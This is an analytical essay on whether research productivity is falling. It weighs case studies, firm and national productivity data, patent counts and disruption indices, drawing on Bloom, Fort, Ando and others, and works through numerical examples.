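In a hypothetical economy with 1,000 researchers, a new field opens every decade. In a field's first decade, each of its researchers produces $800,000 of benefit a year. That figure halves every decade, and researchers gradually move to newer fields, until the field closes after 30 years.

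| Age of field | Researchers | Yearly benefit per researcher | Total yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decade | 600 | $800,000 | $480 million |
| Second decade | 300 | $400,000 | $120 million |
| Third decade | 100 | $200,000 | $20 million |
| All fields | 1,000 | $620,000 | $620 million |

Ten years later, the oldest field has closed, the other two have moved down a row, and a new field has taken the top row. The average is still $620,000. Research productivity in each field falls by three quarters between its first decade and its third, so every complete case study will show that decline, even though research as a whole is as productive as before.

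The result depends on equally productive new fields continuing to open. If each new field starts out 10% less productive than the one before, the average falls by 10% per decade, which is still much less than the 50% fall within each field. If no new field opens for a decade and researchers stay in their current fields, the average halves to $310,000.

The objection also depends on researchers leaving old fields, but demand for better chips kept drawing more researchers into chip research. As more products came to rely on chips, a 1% improvement probably became worth more money, so the benefit per researcher may have fallen less than the percentage gain per researcher, or not at all.

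Bloom accepts the point about new fields. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he says that each field obviously slows down and that the real question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. He says that in the United States they have not, at least since the 1950s. Guzey and colleagues say his remarks confirm that he and his co-authors consider the case studies irrelevant to the general question. That goes too far, since the cases test whether research productivity is constant within a product line, as Guzey and colleagues themselves explain. But the cases cannot support Bloom's claim about new fields, which rests on data for the whole economy.

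### What counts as a new field

In the same interview, Cowen asked how anyone can tell which fields are new. Genetics goes back to Mendel in the 19th century, and Tesla's cars combine the wheel with electricity. Bloom replied that the first cars may well have been electric and that recent progress in electric cars came mainly from better batteries. He suggested looking for new fields among patents that cite little earlier work.

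The definition of a field can determine whether progress appears to slow. If every new battery chemistry counts as a new field, old fields run out quickly and new ones keep replacing them, whereas the same discoveries appear as continued progress if all work on batteries since 1900 counts as one field. Computer vision was already an established field when deep learning took over, so the work that followed could count as either a new field or a continuation of the old one.

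New fields don't always have high research productivity, either. When Cowen asked where progress had not slowed, Bloom named AI, social media and genetic medicine, but he was guessing from the value that investors place on companies in those areas. In a dissertation from the same year, Besiroglu found that progress per researcher in machine learning was falling. Both can be right, because a young field can keep up its pace by adding ever more researchers. But such a field adds less to overall research productivity than its rapid progress suggests.

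### What a fair sample would need

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by fixing the list of cases before looking at the results. For example, they might follow every language benchmark released in 2018 for the same number of years. Benchmarks on which nobody improved the results would count as zero progress, and the work spent on them would still count as effort. Repeating this for benchmarks from later years would show whether newer benchmarks yield as much progress per researcher as older ones did, if progress on different benchmarks can be put on a common scale.

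For technology in general, defining fields by their purpose rather than their method would help. The price of light, for example, which Bloom and colleagues dropped as a case, covers candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs in one series. A similar series for the cost of a calculation would include relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. Such a series continues when one technology replaces another, so it captures some of the gains from new fields. It would still miss entirely new purposes, and the effort series would be even harder to compile because it would have to include work on every competing method.

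For machine learning, the data from Ott and colleagues come closest to a fair sample. They include neglected benchmarks as well as famous ones, and the number of papers that use each dataset could serve as a rough measure of effort. But the data cover only two areas and miss many record results. Paper counts also leave out computing power and failed work that was never published.

Another way to avoid hand-picked cases is to study every company with available data. What's New Under the Sun describes Bloom and colleagues' data on publicly traded American firms as their response to the worry that the case studies are unusual.

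## What firms, industries and whole economies show

Case studies each follow one technology, so they can't show how common falling research productivity is or whether new fields make up for declines in old ones. To answer these questions, economists have used company accounts, industry statistics and national productivity figures. These sources cover far more of the economy but measure innovation much less directly than transistor counts or corn yields do.

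### Listed American companies

Bloom and colleagues took their company data from Compustat, a database of publicly traded firms' accounts. They wanted a more representative sample than their case studies and a way to test growth models that treat each firm as a separate product line. If the number of chipmakers grows as fast as chip research, for example, the effort per company stays the same. Research productivity could then be constant within each company even though it falls for chips as a whole.

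Companies in different industries have no common unit of technical progress, so Bloom and colleagues used growth in sales, market value (the total worth of a company's shares), employment and revenue per worker. They averaged each one over a decade to smooth out good and bad years.

The link between these measures and innovation is indirect. Earlier research found that a company's market value jumps on news of a patent and that companies with more patents later grow faster in sales and employment. In standard models, a company that becomes more productive ends up larger but doesn't earn more per worker, because it keeps hiring until its revenue per worker matches that of other firms. By that reasoning, sales and employment are better signs of innovation than revenue per worker.

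Bloom and colleagues measured each company's research effort by dividing its research budget by the wage of skilled workers to get a number of effective researchers. Suppose a company's sales grow by 10% a year in the 1980s with 100 effective researchers, and by 8% a year in the 1990s with 160. Its growth per 100 researchers falls from 10 percentage points to 5, so its research productivity has halved.

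"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" starts with 15,128 companies that had reported research spending since 1980. To enter the main sample, a company needed at least three yearly growth figures in a decade, positive average growth in that decade and usable data for two decades in a row. The decades were the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015, which leaves out the financial crisis years of 2008 and 2009. These rules cut the sample for sales to 1,712 companies, of which only 149 had data for all four decades.

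| Measure of a company's growth | Change in research productivity per year, two decades of data | Three decades | Four decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −13.6% | −11.1% | −12.3% |
| Market value | −12.2% | −9.2% | −8.8% |
| Employment | −10.3% | −14.5% | −11.5% |
| Revenue per worker | −7.9% | −4.5% | −4.2% |

Research productivity fell in every version. Bloom and colleagues put the average decline at about 9% a year, or a 2.5-fold fall per decade. At that rate, a company needs about 15 times as many researchers as it did 30 years earlier to grow equally fast.

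Companies vary widely around these averages. Among the 1,712 companies with two decades of sales data, research productivity rose in 22% and fell in the rest. It changed by less than 1% a year in either direction in only 3% of companies, so very few fit a model with constant research productivity.

Productivity rose at a smaller share of companies over longer periods, 12% of those with three decades of data and 15% of those with four. Sales growth depends on much besides research, so some of the 22% were probably just lucky in their second decade.

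### How the choice of companies affects the result

In the chip industry, research productivity fell because effort rose while progress stayed steady. Among listed companies, growth itself also slowed. In the two-decade sales sample, research effort doubled and research productivity fell 3.9-fold, which means sales growth roughly halved.

Some of that slowdown would happen even if research never became harder. Companies often go public while they are growing fast, and few can keep up that pace once they are large. In a sample that follows the same companies from one decade to the next, this slower growth will show up as falling research productivity.

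The rule that drops decades of negative growth could also distort the result. Bloom and colleagues adopted it because innovation doesn't make a company shrink. But it removes companies that went from growth to decline, which would have steepened the average fall, and companies that recovered from a bad decade, which would have reduced it.

Very slow growth causes a different problem. If a company's sales growth drops from 10% to 0.1% a year, its measured research productivity falls 100-fold even if its research effort stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore tried several other rules, here applied to sales over three decades.

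| Rule | Companies | Change in research productivity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 469 | −11.1% |
| Count any growth below 1% a year, including negative growth, as 1% | 986 | −10.3% |
| Do the same, and also trim an equal number of the highest growth rates | 986 | −8.9% |
| Use median instead of mean growth within each decade | 586 | −9.2% |
| Keep only companies whose research effort rose | 356 | −12.3% |
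| Drop companies that shrank on average in any decade | 367 | −14.4% |

Adding back the shrinking companies more than doubles the sample and lowers the annual decline in research productivity by a fifth at most, so excluding them doesn't produce the result. In the wider sample, however, more than half of the decline comes from slower sales growth, because research effort grows by only 4.1% a year, compared with 6.7% in the main sample.

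All of these checks still leave out companies with data for only one decade. These include many young firms, which may do the most productive research. Like the case studies, the company data therefore follow old lines of research and miss what replaces them.

Companies can also grow at each other's expense. Suppose two rivals each employ 100 researchers, and each grows by 5% a year because their market does. Each then doubles its research staff to win the other's customers, but neither succeeds. Their sales still grow by 5% a year, so measured research productivity halves, even if their products improve twice as fast. Conversely, a company that takes a rival's customers looks innovative even if its products are no better.

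What's New Under the Sun calls these growth measures crude, because a company that invents nothing can grow by entering a new market. It considers the company data not very convincing on their own but gives them more weight because they agree with the case studies. That judgment seems about right for the direction of the change, but the figure of 9% a year deserves less trust because part of it reflects companies growing older.

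### Manufacturing and the returns to research

Bloom and colleagues also used the US Census of Manufacturing, which covers unlisted firms as well. They found that research productivity fell by 7.8% a year. It fell by 6.0% when they counted growth below 1% as 1%, and by 4.9% when they also trimmed the highest growth rates.

Another version of the analysis measures research effort by the number of scientists each firm employed, rather than by its research budget divided by a wage. By this measure, research productivity fell by 6.0% a year. A head count leaves out equipment, but it doesn't depend on the choice of wage, so that choice can't be the main reason for the decline.

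Other economists have reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Census Bureau data. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The surveys they used covered roughly 40,000 businesses a year across the economy in recent years. Earlier surveys had concentrated on large manufacturers, so they weighted the later ones to resemble them.

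They treat a company's past research as a stock of knowledge that loses value over time. They estimate the elasticity of output with respect to that stock, which is the percentage by which output rises when the stock grows by 1%. This elasticity rose substantially over the four decades. The marginal return, which is the extra revenue a company earns each year from one more dollar of research stock, doubled whether they assumed that knowledge loses 10% or 30% of its value each year.

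Ando and colleagues conclude that research has become better at finding useful ideas. They also ask why managers would keep raising research budgets if research productivity were falling by 8% to 10% a year, and why business publications barely mention the problem.

An invented company shows how both sets of findings can be true.

| | Early period | Late period |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $1 billion | $4 billion |
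| Stock of past research | $100 million | $400 million |
| Elasticity | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Revenue gain from $1 million more research | 0.05% | 0.025% |
| The same gain in dollars | $500,000 | $1 million |

Each extra million dollars of research raises revenue by half as large a percentage as before, but it earns twice as many dollars because the company is four times as large. Ignoring any adjustment for wages, Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity. Ando and colleagues would record a doubling of returns. A manager would have good reason to hire more researchers, so rising research budgets are weak evidence against a fall in the percentage gain per researcher.

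Ando and colleagues also have to explain why returns doubled, since companies should keep adding research until the last dollar only just pays for itself. In their model, this happens when

marginal return = cost of research × (interest rate + obsolescence rate)

where the obsolescence rate is the share of its value that a company's knowledge loses each year. With the cost set at 1, an interest rate of 5% and an obsolescence rate of 15%, research has to earn 20% a year. If the required return doubles to 40% and the interest rate falls to 3%, obsolescence must have risen to 37%.

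Actual interest rates and the after-tax cost of research both fell over the period. Ando and colleagues considered two other explanations, employers' power to hold down researchers' pay and the cost of adjusting to new knowledge, and found that neither was large enough. They infer that knowledge now becomes obsolete much faster, because rivals replace each other's products sooner. A separate test supports this. Companies cut their own research when rivals invest more, and Ando and colleagues estimate that this rivalry has increased sharply since 1990.

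If they are right, part of the decline in company-level research productivity comes from competition, and discoveries need not have become harder to make. But they infer the rise in obsolescence from companies' behaviour rather than observing it directly. They also leave weak aggregate productivity growth unexplained. When a better product replaces an older one, customers keep the improvement, so faster replacement should raise productivity across the economy unless most of the gain is only a transfer of sales.

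### Companies and industries in other countries

What's New Under the Sun describes work by Boeing and Hünermund, who repeated the American company analysis for Germany and China using growth in sales per effective researcher. They found a decline in Germany similar to the American one and a much steeper decline in China.

The German result is especially useful because its sample is broadly representative of firms that do research, so a bias from stock-exchange listing would not explain it. The American and Chinese samples contain only listed companies. The steeper decline in China may reflect how quickly research budgets grew there rather than poor returns to effort.

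Results are less uniform for industries. Miyagawa and Ishikawa, in a working paper that What's New Under the Sun also summarises, measured TFP growth per effective researcher between 1996 and 2015. Research productivity rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others. The overall decline was not statistically significant.

They also compared manufacturing as a whole in Japan, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found a decline in all five. Results for information services were mixed. In Germany, for example, that sector's TFP grew faster per effective researcher in 2006–2015 than in 1996–2005.

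Twenty years is a short period for such a test. The second decade includes the financial crisis, which lowered output for reasons unrelated to research and so made a decline more likely. The German rise in information services despite the crisis is a hint that newer sectors can escape the pattern, although TFP is harder to measure in services than in manufacturing.

### The American economy since the 1930s

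National figures include every industry, new and old, so they can show whether new fields have made up for the decline within existing ones, as long as TFP is an acceptable measure of innovation.

Bloom and colleagues compared American TFP growth with total research effort. Yearly TFP figures do not go back far enough, so for the 1930s and 1940s they used averages for each decade by the economist Robert Gordon. TFP grew by 1.82% a year in the 1930s and by 1.01% a year between 2000 and 2014, while research effort rose 23-fold. Guzey and colleagues reproduce the calculation:

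(1.82 ÷ 1.01) × 23 ≈ 41

Research productivity therefore fell about 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year. Most of the fall comes from the rise in effort. Even if growth had stayed at its 1930s rate, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold.

Bloom and colleagues conclude that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate. This goes further than their case studies because it implies that new products and industries have not been productive enough to offset the decline in research productivity elsewhere.

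Paul Romer, whose 1990 model predicts faster growth as research expands, has also moved away from that prediction. Guzey and colleagues quote a 2018 interview in which he says his model predicted "much too fast an acceleration" as the number of researchers grew. He suggests that growth did not accelerate because research is hard to speed up by adding people quickly, or because each discovery leaves fewer others to find.

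### The dispute over TFP

Guzey and colleagues reject the national result because they think nobody should use TFP to measure innovation. Their main example is the decade from 1973 to 1982, when American TFP fell by about 2%. In the same years, by their count, the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. All three figures come from the data behind the case studies.

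If TFP growth equals research effort times research productivity, a fall in TFP implies that research productivity was negative and that the country was losing technology. Guzey and colleagues call this absurd. They anticipate the objection that the decade was an unusual economic crisis, and reply that a measure that falls during a recession regardless of what engineers achieve is tracking the state of the economy.

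They also point to longer periods without net TFP growth in other countries. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. In both France and the United Kingdom, TFP was lower in 2019 than in 2003. Few people would say that these countries' technology got worse over those periods.

Guzey and colleagues are right that TFP growth and innovation can differ for decades. TFP also depends on factors other than technology, such as how fully factories are used. If technology improves by 1% a year while these factors lower output by 1.2% a year, TFP falls by 0.2% a year, which is about how fast American TFP fell from 1973 to 1982.

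Correcting for such influences can also make research look less productive. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Charles Jones that splits TFP into physical technology and a term for misallocated resources. If workers and capital moved to better uses over time, part of the measured TFP growth came from that movement, and technology improved more slowly than TFP. Research productivity would then have fallen by more than the headline figure.

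The critics also object that TFP misses the value of free products. Sales of *Encyclopaedia Britannica* counted towards national output. Wikipedia, which replaced it, has more than 60 times as many articles but almost no revenue, so the switch reduced measured output even though readers gained. Guzey and colleagues add that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are the largest employers of Harvard and MIT graduates, and that talented people increasingly work on free products. They also cite research by Łukasz Rachel in which companies that provide leisure draw innovation away from the rest of the economy and slow TFP growth.

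In their 2021 response to the critics, Bloom and his co-authors say they focus on exponential growth because it underlies the long rise in living standards. That is a reason to study exponential growth, but it doesn't show that TFP captures all innovation.

Bloom and colleagues give a better answer in their article. Research inputs in their data typically double every 10 to 15 years, so the true growth rate of output would have had to double just as often for research productivity to stay constant. A measure that misses the same amount of growth every year would still show that rise.

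Official statistics would have to miss a great deal of growth to explain the national decline in research productivity. If research productivity had stayed constant, the 23-fold rise in effort would have raised annual growth from 1.82% in the 1930s to about 42% by the 2000s. If the statistics missed one percentage point of annual growth in both periods, the decline in research productivity would shrink only from 41-fold to 32-fold.

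The critics' own valuation of the internet provides a more demanding test. They ask whether readers earning $200,000 would rather keep that salary without the internet or earn $100,000 with it. Someone who chooses the lower salary values the internet at least as much as a doubling of income. If the internet were worth exactly that much to everyone, and the gain arrived evenly over 30 years, it would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, bringing the total to 3.3%. Research productivity would still have fallen about 13-fold since the 1930s.

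That calculation favours the critics, because it counts no unpriced benefits, such as free radio broadcasts, for the 1930s. Some readers might value the internet at far more than half their income, but even that is unlikely to raise growth to near 42% a year. TFP is therefore a poor measure of how much innovation took place in a given decade or country, but it is good enough to show that American growth did not rise in proportion to research effort.

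Guzey and colleagues could still argue that the rise in effort is overstated. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that researchers' average ability fell from 1960 onward, by about 1.2% a year if the decline was steady. At that rate, the average researcher in the middle of the 2000–2014 period would have been about 57% as able as in 1960. Adjusting for this would shrink the 41-fold decline in research productivity to about 24-fold.

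The right correction may be smaller, because the wage adjustment may already remove some of the effect, or larger, because ability may also have fallen before 1960. Falling ability can plausibly explain a modest share of the national decline.

### The measures side by side

The table compares the broad measures with the case studies. The last column gives β, the exponent that measures how quickly research productivity falls as technology advances. Except for machine learning, the values of β come from Bloom and colleagues, who assume no duplication effect. Where they report several versions, the table gives the range.

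| Subject | Change in research productivity per year | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Four crops, seed research only, 1969–2009 | −3.4% to −9.9% | 7 to 21 | 2.5 to 7.2 |
| Four crops, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −6.2% | 11 to 21, never for cotton | −0.9 to 4.5 |
| Cancer and heart disease, 1968–2011 | −0.6% to −10.1% | 7 to 116 | not comparable |
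| Machine-learning benchmarks, to about 2020 | −4% to −26% | 2.3 to 17 | below 1, with duplication estimated separately |
| Listed US companies, three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 5 to 15 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| US manufacturing firms | −7.8% | 9 | not available |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 13 to 14 | 3.1 to 3.4 |

The disease figures have no β because they measure progress in years of life saved, not in percentages. The economy has a range because the 2017 working paper gave 3.4 and the published article gave 3.1.

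Research productivity (second column) fell at similar rates for chips and the whole economy, by 6.8% and 5.1% a year respectively, but β is more than 15 times as large for the economy.

The difference arises because β measures the fall per unit of progress, whereas the second column measures it per year. With no duplication effect, each 1% improvement in technology lowers research productivity by β%, so

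yearly fall in research productivity = β × yearly progress

Chip research loses only 0.2% of its productivity for each 1% increase in transistor counts, but those counts grew by 35% a year, so the yearly loss was 7%. Research across the whole economy loses 3.4% of its productivity for each 1% increase in TFP, which grew by only about 1.5% a year, so the yearly loss was about 5%. The yearly loss was larger in chips because transistor counts grew so much faster than TFP.

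Each time transistor counts double, the industry needs about 15% more researchers to keep up the same pace, whereas the country needs roughly 9 to 11 times as many each time total factor productivity (TFP) doubles. But transistor counts double every two years, while TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes about 46 years to double.

Computers are useful in nearly every industry, so companies had good reason to put more money into chips even as research productivity fell. Ranking fields by the yearly decline in their research productivity would wrongly place chips among those with the worst returns to research.

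The comparison of β has its own weakness because it depends on the unit of progress, even when progress is measured in percentages. A chip with four times as many transistors in the same area has only twice as many along each edge. Measured along the edge, chips improved by about 17.5% a year instead of 35%, which doubles β to 0.4. Research productivity still falls by 6.8% a year, because halving every growth rate lowers productivity by the same proportion in every year.

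Nobody knows what rise in transistor counts is equivalent to a doubling of national productivity. Chips would have the same β as the economy only on a scale that showed them improving by about 2% a year. Few people would accept such a scale for the decades after 1971, so diminishing returns were probably milder in chips than in the economy as a whole. The exact ratio between the two values of β is much less meaningful, because it depends on the scale chosen.

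Differences in the yearly decline are also hard to interpret for companies. Their research productivity falls by around 9% a year, faster than the national figure, partly because the company samples follow the same firms as they age, while the economy keeps gaining new ones. If new firms are more productive at research than old ones, the national decline should be slower than the decline within firms, as observed. Even so, new firms and fields did not bring the national decline close to zero.

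The broad evidence makes a decline in machine-learning research productivity unsurprising, but it does little to narrow the range of 4% to 26% a year.

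## What patents, papers and research teams show

Company sales and national productivity depend on much besides research, so growth per researcher can fall even if ideas are no harder to find. In *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. The engine (research) may be getting weaker, but the car may also be driving uphill. Patents, scientific papers and the make-up of research teams reflect research more directly than growth does, though each has its own problems as a measure of ideas.

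### Patents per research dollar

Early studies found that patents per researcher or per research dollar were falling in the United States and other countries from the 1970s. That decline helped inspire the growth models in which ideas become harder to find, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues recount in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026, first published in 2025).

They find no such decline among American companies as a whole. They linked US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021 and took research spending from government surveys of about 45,000 firms a year. They counted only patents that companies applied for through 2016, because the patent office can take five years or more to grant one.

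Real research spending rose 2.9-fold between the late 1970s and the mid-2010s, and patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among listed companies alone, patents per research dollar ended the period lower. Bloom and colleagues used listed companies for their main firm-level estimates, but these companies' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%.

Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices rather than skilled wages, which biases the result against their conclusion. If skilled wages rose by a third more than prices over the period, the number of effective researchers rose only about 2.2-fold, and patents per effective researcher doubled.

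A simple count gives a trivial patent the same weight as an important one, so the analysis also used two measures of quality. One is the number of times other companies' patents cite a patent in its first five years. The other is the number of "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both measures rose per research dollar, even among listed companies. Breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

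It is clearer that the ratio of patents to spending did not fall sharply than that it rose. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay about the 2025 version, notes that the ratio varies too much for anyone to be confident that it increased. The surveys also came to cover more small firms and non-manufacturers, which may patent more or less per dollar than other firms.

### Patent law and software

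The number of patents can also rise without any increase in ideas. In 1982 Congress created a specialised court for patent appeals, which generally strengthened patent holders' rights, and rulings in the 1990s made it easier to patent software. Stronger or broader patent rights give companies a reason to file more patents for the same amount of invention. If companies patented half of their inventions in 1980 and all of them in 2015, patents per research dollar would double with no change in research productivity. Patent counts can also understate invention, because companies keep some inventions secret.

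The kinds of companies that patent have changed too. Manufacturers' share of patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, and their share of breakthroughs fell from 73% to 12%. In the 2010s, the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data processing, produced 37% of breakthroughs. Some of this shift may be due to reclassification, because a company that closes its factories but keeps designing products no longer counts as a manufacturer.

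The breakthrough measure limits the effect of a surge in trivial patents, but software can still distort it in other ways. A new field such as the internet brings new vocabulary, so its early patents differ from older ones and resemble later ones almost automatically. The data therefore can't show how much of the rise in patents per dollar comes from better research and how much from changes in law and industry.

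### What an extra dollar of research brings

An average for all companies can change just because different companies do the research, so Fort and colleagues also compared each company with itself over time. They estimated that the elasticity of a company's patents with respect to its research spending rose from 0.26 in the late 1970s to 0.48 in the 2010s.

At those values, a company that doubled its research got about 20% more patents in the early period and about 39% more in the late one. Patents would double too only if the elasticity were 1, so returns to research within a company still diminish, but less than they used to.

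Surveys of research spending miss many patenting firms, so Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis with three broader measures of effort: payroll in research laboratories, payroll in professional and management offices, and total payroll. The elasticities were generally flat or rising for all three.

The estimates do not isolate the effect of spending, since a company with a promising product may increase both its research budget and its patent filings. Fort and colleagues reply that this bias could explain the rising elasticity only if it grew over time, which would be odd if good ideas were running out. That is reasonable, but changes in patent law could also have strengthened the link between budgets and filings.

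They also looked for a decline in patenting common to all companies after accounting for the companies' research. They found a statistically significant long-run decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis, but one of those is the most direct version, which compares patents with research spending.

This last test is hard to interpret in either direction because the estimated elasticity changes over time, which makes the common trend depend on the unit used to measure research. With elasticities of 0.26 and 0.48, recording research in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would raise the late-period level about 4.6-fold relative to the early one, without any change in what companies did. The averages and elasticities are therefore better evidence than the common trend.

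### From patents to growth

If companies get at least as many patents per dollar as before, any slowdown may come from inventions adding less to growth. Fort and colleagues tested this by comparing the growth of a company's patent stock (all the patents it has obtained so far) with the growth of its sales per worker over the same five years.

The link between patent growth and growth in sales per worker became stronger. In 1977–1982, companies whose patent stock grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But after allowing for patents, size and age, the growth in sales per worker common to all patenting companies fell from the early 1990s onwards.

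Total sales of patenting companies fell by about 6% between 2007 and 2012, the years around the financial crisis, even though patents predicted growth of 2 percentage points. Job cuts subtracted 5 points and other factors another 3.

A drag on all companies could explain why Bloom and colleagues found declining growth per researcher at listed companies. Their measure relates research directly to sales, so it would count such a drag as a fall in research productivity.

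Several factors may explain that drag. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may benefit less from each other's ideas than they once did. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by Goldschlag's employer, the Economic Innovation Group, adds slower labour force growth and established firms' use of political connections. Asterisk cites research in which less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. It also reports that, in the 2025 version of the study, the average patent's stock market value fell.

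A strong link between patents and sales at individual companies doesn't prove that patents raise growth overall, because companies with more patents may just take customers from their rivals. Ando and colleagues infer that rivals now make each other's products obsolete faster. If so, part of the drag that Fort and colleagues treat as separate from ideas could be damage that companies' research does to their competitors.

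The study's figures also suggest a mild decline in growth per research dollar. Patents predict 8 percentage points of sales growth in the first 20 years and 11 in the last 20. If research spending rose at a steady rate, it was about 1.8 times as high in the last 20 years as in the first 20, so predicted growth per dollar would have fallen by about a quarter between the two periods. This is a rough estimate because the growth figures are rounded to whole points, but the decline is far smaller than the 9% a year that Bloom and colleagues found among listed companies.

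Fort and colleagues offer reasons why predicted growth did not keep up with spending. For example, breakthroughs arrive in unpredictable bursts. The data also cover only sales by American establishments, so they may miss much of the return when a company designs a product in California and makes it abroad.

### More patents, slower percentage growth

Fort and colleagues define research productivity as new patents divided by research spending, while Bloom and colleagues define it as a percentage growth rate divided by research effort. The two measures can move in opposite directions.

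| | Start | 40 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 100 units | 300 units |
| New patents per year | 50,000 | 225,000 |
| New patents per unit of effort | 500 | 750 |
| All patents so far | 1 million | 5.7 million |
| Growth of the patent stock | 5% | 4% |
| Growth per 100 units of effort | 5 points | 1.3 points |

Patents per unit of effort rise by half, but the percentage growth from each unit falls by almost three quarters. With no duplication effect, this happens when β is between 0 and 1. A rise in patents per researcher is therefore evidence against a β above 1, if patents are a good measure of ideas, but it is compatible with the value of 0.2 for chips.

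The actual patent stock did better than in the example. Fort and colleagues report that its growth rate rose over the period, though with large swings. But research spending rose 2.9-fold, so the growth rate would have had to rise by the same factor to keep percentage growth per research dollar constant. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their elasticities predict more patents, not necessarily faster percentage growth in patents.

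The right measure depends on what a patent adds to the economy. If each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, the patent count measures ideas as Bloom and colleagues define them, and research productivity rose. Patents' contribution to growth should then have risen more than fourfold, as the number of patents per year did. The predicted contribution rose much less, which suggests that the average patent now adds a smaller percentage, or that some of its effect is missing from the sales data.

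### Have papers and patents become less disruptive?

Another way to weigh discoveries is to ask whether they replace earlier work or build on it. Researchers often use the disruption index, which *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) defines as

D = (n_f − n_b) ÷ (n_f + n_b + n_r)

Here n_f is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, n_b is the number that cite both, and n_r is the number that cite only the references. Analysts often count citations over five years. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a paper scores 1 if all the later papers counted cite it without citing any of its references.

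Suppose 10 later papers cite only the new paper, 5 cite it together with its references, and 85 cite only the references. The index is (10 − 5) ÷ 100, or 0.05.

In 2023 Park and colleagues reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less disruptive on average. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of such research, lists further studies with the same result. In one, of 463,000 physics papers, disruptiveness declined from about the 1960s on a measure designed to resist manipulation of the number of references.

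The most damaging criticism is that some papers' references are missing from the database. When a paper has no recorded references, n_b and n_r are both zero, so it gets the maximum score of 1 if it has been cited at least once. If these errors were more common in older records, the average disruption score would fall over time even if science had not changed.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) checked random samples of the papers and patents with these perfect scores against the original documents, and found that 93% of the sampled papers and 98% of the sampled patents did have references. Once the analysis accounted for these records, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

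*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) disputes this. It keeps the records without references but adds a term to the statistical model to account for their high scores. Disruption still declines. Papers from 1969 score about 0.013 lower than those from the mid-1940s, a statistically significant difference.

In the same model, papers without recorded references score 0.69 higher than others, which is why missing references matter so much. If the share of such papers fell by two percentage points, the average score would drop by 0.014, slightly more than the whole decline up to 1969. Accounting for them directly is a good answer to this criticism, but it doesn't correct the scores of papers for which the database has only some of the references.

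Longer reference lists can also lower a paper's score without any change in its influence. If the new paper in the example cites more earlier work, and the number of later papers citing only those references rises from 85 to 185, its score halves to 0.025. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) finds that leaving this count, n_r, out of the formula changes the trend. It also attributes part of another apparent decline, in unusual combinations of cited work, to changes in how scientists choose references and in the benchmark for what counts as unusual.

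*The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) questions whether a formula based on citation habits can measure disruption at all. It responds to a paper in *Science* that used the index to argue that older academics do less disruptive work. The objection has merit because a scientist may cite an old paper out of courtesy or leave out a famous one that every reader knows.

Even a real fall in average disruption would not by itself show that research productivity had fallen, because the index measures how disruptive the average paper is, not how much the average researcher produces. If 5% of 1,000 papers are highly disruptive in one decade and 1% of 5,000 in another, both decades have 50 highly disruptive papers. Productivity, measured as highly disruptive papers per researcher, has fallen only if it took more researchers to produce the second 50.

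Counting papers per researcher has also become less informative, because a higher count may reflect faster writing rather than more ideas. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers' output rose by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background, as they adopted language models. It also cites a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%.

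### The burden of knowledge

If ideas become harder to find, one possible reason is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute anything new. In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly. Specialists know less outside their own area, so they need larger teams to solve problems that span several areas.

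Jones found that as knowledge grew, inventors were older at their first invention and worked in larger teams. Later evidence mostly fits this account. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) summarises a review by Matt Clancy, who found that academics publish their first solo paper and do Nobel-winning work at older ages than they used to. Researchers also move between fields less often, and their teams and reference lists have grown. The evidence on age is more mixed for patents than for papers.

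Fort and colleagues point out that Jones uses a model to link these trends to economic growth but doesn't show the link in data. Simple arithmetic suggests that the direct effects, even combined, are much smaller than the 18-fold rise in effort per doubling of transistor counts. A researcher who starts at 27 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses 5% of a career. If each result takes four specialists instead of two, and they work no faster, results per researcher halve. The burden could do more damage if narrow specialists miss ideas that a generalist would have seen, but team sizes and ages don't measure that.

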